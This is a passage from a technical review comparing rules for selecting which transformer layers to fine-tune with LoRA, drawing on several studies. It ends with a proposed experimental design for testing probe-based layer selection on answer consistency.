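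Results in larger models depended heavily on the task. In Qwen3-8B, training the five highest-scoring layers gave 75.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 61.3% for the five lowest-scoring layers and 70.4% for all layers. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, no choice of five layers scored above 79.4%, while training all layers gave 89.3%. In LLaMA2-7B, every choice of five layers scored below 9% on GSM8K, while training all layers gave 20.2%, so the number of layers mattered far more there than which layers were trained. The experiments on these larger models did not include a control with randomly chosen layers.

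Xu and colleagues also found that raw gradients did not reliably identify the best layers to train. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the early layers were the best to train but had the smallest gradients. This counts against *Aletheia*'s rule, although a poor ranking does less harm when half the layers get adapters.

Their analysis also suggests why choosing layers one by one can fail. Two layers may learn the same correction, in which case training both adds little. Let ρ, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the chosen layers interact. Under a quadratic approximation of the loss,

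joint gain ≥ (sum of the layers' separate gains) / (1 + ρ).

At ρ = 0.2, the layers together keep at least 83% of their separate gains, but at ρ = 0.8 the guarantee falls to 56%. If neighbouring layers interact most, it's safer to spread the adapters out. Choosing layers by probe score could easily put them next to each other instead, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores.

Layer depth also affects training speed, because the gradient computation can stop at the earliest adapter, so later adapters train faster. In Qwen3-8B, training the five lowest-scoring layers, which are near the output, was 55 to 75% faster than training all layers, while training the five highest-scoring layers was 32 to 45% faster. Any rule that picks late layers will therefore look efficient, whether or not they are good layers to train.

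### How much a layer changes its input

Two studies train the layers that change their inputs most. In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) run 100 prompts through the model and average the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden states before and after each layer. They train adapters only on layers where this average is below 0.85. For example, a layer that turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) has a similarity of 0.71 and gets an adapter, while one that turns it into (1, 0.2) has a similarity of 0.98 and stays frozen.

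The aim of the fine-tuning was to teach a model a new task without damaging its other abilities. Each cell in the table gives the average percentage accuracy on mathematics, the new task, followed by that on commonsense questions. The random and selected sets contain the same number of layers.

| Model | Untrained | All layers | Random layers | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6 / 33.4 | 51.8 / 25.8 | 51.4 / 27.1 | 52.2 / 31.8 |
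| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.0 / 59.1 | 65.8 / 43.8 | 65.3 / 56.7 | 66.9 / 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3 / 32.0 | 64.0 / 25.4 | 64.3 / 29.1 | 64.8 / 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 / 64.4 | 55.4 / 37.0 | 55.7 / 38.5 | 56.2 / 46.2 |

The choice of layers hardly affected how well the models learned mathematics. Tuning the selected layers beat tuning random ones by only 0.5 to 1.6 points, and tuning random layers did about as well as tuning all of them. The choice affected commonsense accuracy more, with selected layers beating random ones by 1.4 to 7.7 points.

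Some of the lost commonsense accuracy may be due to badly formatted answers. After all-layer training, Llama-3-8B scored 18.5% on a test with three options per question, below the 33% it would get by guessing, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer. Training the same model on code, by contrast, raised its average commonsense score from 32.0% to more than 60%. A test of consistency training could similarly overstate inconsistency if it counts badly formatted answers as changed ones.

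*Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* uses centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead of cosine similarity. CKA compares how a set of prompts relate to one another before and after a layer. If the layer leaves all these relations unchanged, CKA is 1. The method trains the half of the layers with the lowest CKA.

Cosine similarity and CKA can give different results for the same layer. If a layer adds the same large vector to every hidden state, cosine similarity may fall a lot, but CKA stays at 1 because the differences between prompts are unchanged. CKA may be the better measure for consistency, because hidden states for two paraphrases can be almost parallel and still lead to different answers.

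With this rule, LLaMA 2-7B reached 47.3% on GSM8K, compared with 42.9% for all-layer LoRA. Mistral-7B reached 72.8%, compared with 69.5%, while Gemma-7B scored slightly lower, at 74.6% compared with 75.1%. But the all-layer figures come from an earlier paper, so part of each gap may be due to differences in training.

A comparison with training the middle half of the layers is more informative, because the researchers ran both themselves. With ordinary LoRA, across three models and four tests in mathematics and coding, the CKA rule scored higher than the middle layers six times and lower six times. Its average lead was 0.5 points, all from one result, Mistral-7B on a coding test, where it led by 7.6 points. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it beat the middle layers by only 0.2 points with the small model RoBERTa.

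The evidence on Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct output, also conflicts. Pang and colleagues justify their rule by showing that layers with low input-output similarity tend to have high Fisher information, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91. Yet in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, choosing layers by Fisher information gave DeBERTa a GLUE average of only 80.8, compared with 88.2 for the CKA rule. The studies used different similarity measures and kinds of model, either of which might explain the conflict.

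Both similarity rules depend only on the prompts, so they select the same layers for the same prompts, whether the goal is to improve mathematics or to make answers consistent.

### Removing a layer's contribution

The method in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* scores layers by deleting parts of them. For each prompt, it records the probability p that the untrained model gives its most likely next token. It then sets the output of layer l's attention heads to zero, and in a separate run does the same with the layer's MLP. The score is

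I_l = average over prompts of |p − p without attention| + |p − p without MLP|.

If p is 0.8 normally, 0.6 without attention and 0.9 without the MLP, the prompt adds 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The paper is mainly about path patching, which traces how an adapter's effect passes through other parts of the model. But it uses path patching only to analyse trained adapters, and chooses layers with this simpler deletion test.

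The researchers compared the rule with three simple alternatives on Chinese instructions in a 36-layer model. The table shows perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the actual text a higher probability.

| Layers trained | First | Last | Random | Highest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.06 | 24.86 | 24.62 | 21.05 |
| 12 | 14.06 | 15.00 | 16.42 | 12.32 |
| 24 | 7.92 | 9.07 | 8.36 | 7.91 |
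| 28 | 6.55 | 8.04 | 7.30 | 6.97 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

Fine-tuning 12 layers chosen by the rule gave 25% lower perplexity than fine-tuning 12 random layers and 12.4% lower than fine-tuning the first 12. The rule's relative lead over random layers was smaller at every other budget. Fine-tuning the first layers matched the rule at 4 and 24 layers and beat it at 28. Fine-tuning all 36 layers gave less than half the perplexity of the best 12-layer selection.

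On multiple-choice questions, training fewer layers worked slightly better than training all of them. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 59.1% on eight commonsense tests with 8 of its 28 layers trained, and 56.9% with all 28 trained. In repeated runs of several models, the average gain ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 points. Whether layer selection beats all-layer training can therefore depend on the measure, so a consistency study should report both answer margins and flips.

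The best-scoring layers also varied with the training data, as they had for image classifiers. In the analysis of trained adapters, six of the seven highest-scoring layers were the same for English and Chinese instructions. Only three were the same for English instructions and code, when about two would be expected by chance in that 24-layer model. A layer ranking from one kind of task may therefore be of little use for another.

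### Fixed blocks and single layers

The simplest rule requires no layer scores. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divided models into five equal blocks and put adapters in only some blocks, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. In OLMo2-7B, training only the second block gave 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for standard LoRA. The paper reports a largest gain of 10.2%, slightly more than the 9.5-point difference between these scores.

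The gains were smaller in larger models. Training the middle three blocks of OLMo2-13B gave 30%, compared with 27% for standard LoRA, and training the second and third blocks of OLMo2-32B gave 32%, compared with 29%. A 3-point difference would have a standard error of about 1.8 points even with all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Picking the best of several blocks on the same test also inflates that block's lead over standard LoRA. The disadvantage of the outer blocks is clearer. In OLMo2-1B, for example, training only the last block gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for standard LoRA.

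Zhao and colleagues also tested how accurately each layer's output could predict the next token. In OLMo2-32B, accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers and then rose to 60% on MMLU questions within the last 14. Choosing the layers with the highest accuracy would have meant training the last ones, although middle layers were generally the best to train. Weights also changed most in the last layers during ordinary fine-tuning, so choosing layers by weight change would have led to the same mistake. In LoFiT, by contrast, the heads that changed most in a trial round were the best choice. Consistency probes often score high in late layers too, although predicting consistency is a different task from predicting the next token.

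Sweeps of single layers show that an adapter can fail if it is placed too late. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, gave models short programs such as K = apple, B = K, D = B and asked for the value of D. Untrained models could reliably follow chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. Qwen3-8B could follow 20.5 lines with one small adapter at layer 20, but only 5.2 with the same adapter at layer 21.

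The adapter starts a process that the frozen middle layers continue, in which each line of the program picks up information from earlier lines in its chain. An adapter placed after those layers is too late to start this process. In the untrained model, the answer reaches the last token only around layer 32 of 36, so a probe for the answer at that token would probably score highest in layers where an adapter can no longer help.

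Jin and colleagues then tried to predict the last useful layer from measurements on the untrained model. They used activation patching to find where information about the chain moves away from its original token. They fixed the criterion for success in advance, and the prediction met it in three of four new models but missed by five layers in the fourth. Over all nine models, the average error was 2.22 layers, barely better than the 2.27 layers from a rule that always placed the limit at 48% of the model's depth, a percentage they chose after seeing the results.

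Early layers were also the best choice on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Adapters in early layers alone raised accuracy by 11.0 points in Qwen3-8B, 10.6 in OLMo-3-7B and 20.1 in Llama-3.1-8B. Training all layers added 12.8, 10.8 and 20.9 points, while training late layers added only 0.4, 0.9 and 10.7.

### Where the rules disagree

| Study | What the rule needs | Result against all layers | Simple choices it compares |
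|---|---|---|---|
| *Aletheia* | training text and gradients | faster, but higher held-out loss | none |
| Xu and colleagues | gradients, results on earlier tasks | usually worse with five layers | evenly spaced; random in GPT-2 only |
| *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* | prompts | better in two of three large models on GSM8K | first, middle, last and others |
| Pang and colleagues | prompts | slightly better at the task, less damage elsewhere | random |
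| *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* | prompts | more accurate on average, but higher perplexity | random, first, last |
| Zhao and colleagues | nothing | better with the best block | other blocks |

The rules differ most in the depth of the layers they select. In the Llama models that Pang and colleagues studied, Fisher information was high in the first layers, fell with depth and rose again at the end, so their rule probably selects layers at both ends of the model. Zhao and colleagues found that the layers at the ends were the worst ones to train. The studies used different models, and Pang and colleagues did not test training the middle layers, so it's unclear whether the layers they selected were better than the middle ones or only better than random ones.

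None of these results show that choosing layers with a probe would work better than these rules. In LoFiT, probe-selected attention heads beat random heads by more than Pang and colleagues' selected layers beat random layers in mathematics, but the tasks and methods differ too much for a meaningful comparison.

One possible advantage of a consistency probe is that its label concerns consistency, but other rules could also target consistency directly. A researcher could rank layers by the gradients of a loss that penalises disagreement, or by how much deleting a layer's output changes the difference in answer margin between two paraphrases. With the symmetric KL loss, the gradient is zero for pairs whose probabilities already match, so the ranking would depend on the pairs that still need correcting.

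### A fair test

A fair test would give every choice of layers the same number of trainable parameters. In a model with 32 layers of equal size, adapters of rank 16 in eight layers have as many parameters as adapters of rank 4 in all 32. The main comparison could include:

- the eight layers with the highest probe scores
- the eight layers with the lowest probe scores
- at least ten random sets of eight layers
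- the first eight, the middle eight and the last eight layers
- all 32 layers

The comparison needs the contiguous blocks because high probe scores tend to cluster in neighboring layers. If the probe selects layers 17 to 24 and they do well, any block at that depth might have done equally well. An extra all-layer run at rank 16 would show how much performance is lost with the smaller budget. The comparison should also include the gradient and deletion rules, since the question is whether a probe improves on them. Each choice of layers needs its own learning-rate search, with the same number of trials, because a rate that suits eight layers may not suit 32.

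Telling a better choice of layers from a lucky run takes several seeds. If flip rates have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the difference between two choices has a standard error of 0.8 points with three seeds each and 0.45 with ten. Sampling error in the probe scores is a separate source of noise, and it can change the ranking of layers before fine-tuning begins.

The researchers should use separate questions for training and scoring the probes, fine-tuning the adapters, choosing settings and running the final test. Jin and colleagues reported the best single layers for MuSiQue on the same questions they had used to find them, which makes those layers look better than they are. The final test also needs paraphrase styles that are absent from the training data. If the training paraphrases use synonyms and a different word order, the test might use bare keywords, polite requests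 and indirect questions.

The comparison has to report accuracy alongside the flip rate. One useful measure is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every wording. A model that always answers yes never flips, but it scores only 50% on this measure when the yes-or-no questions are balanced. Each choice of layers should also have a run trained for accuracy alone, to show how much the consistency loss contributes.

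Finally, researchers could train each layer on its own and test whether probe scores predict the gains. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Here is an invented example with six layers, where the gain is the fall in flip rate in percentage points and rank 1 is the lowest value:

| Layer | Probe accuracy | Gain | Probe rank | Gain rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
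| 1 | 55% | 4.0 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 62% | 6.5 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| 3 | 70% | 6.0 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| 4 | 78% | 5.0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 83% | 3.0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 81% | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 56. With n layers and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 · 56)/(6 · 35) = −0.6.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the probe ranks the layers in exactly the order of their gains, and −1 that it ranks them in reverse. With only six layers, −0.6 is weak evidence, because about a quarter of random orderings give a correlation at least that far from zero. A deeper model has more layers, but neighbouring layers behave alike, so 32 layers provide less evidence than 32 independent observations would.

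The correlation also gives every layer equal weight, while selection depends mostly on the highest-ranked ones. In this example, the two layers with the best probes gain 2.25 points on average, compared with 4.33 for a layer picked at random and 6.25 for the two layers that gain the most.
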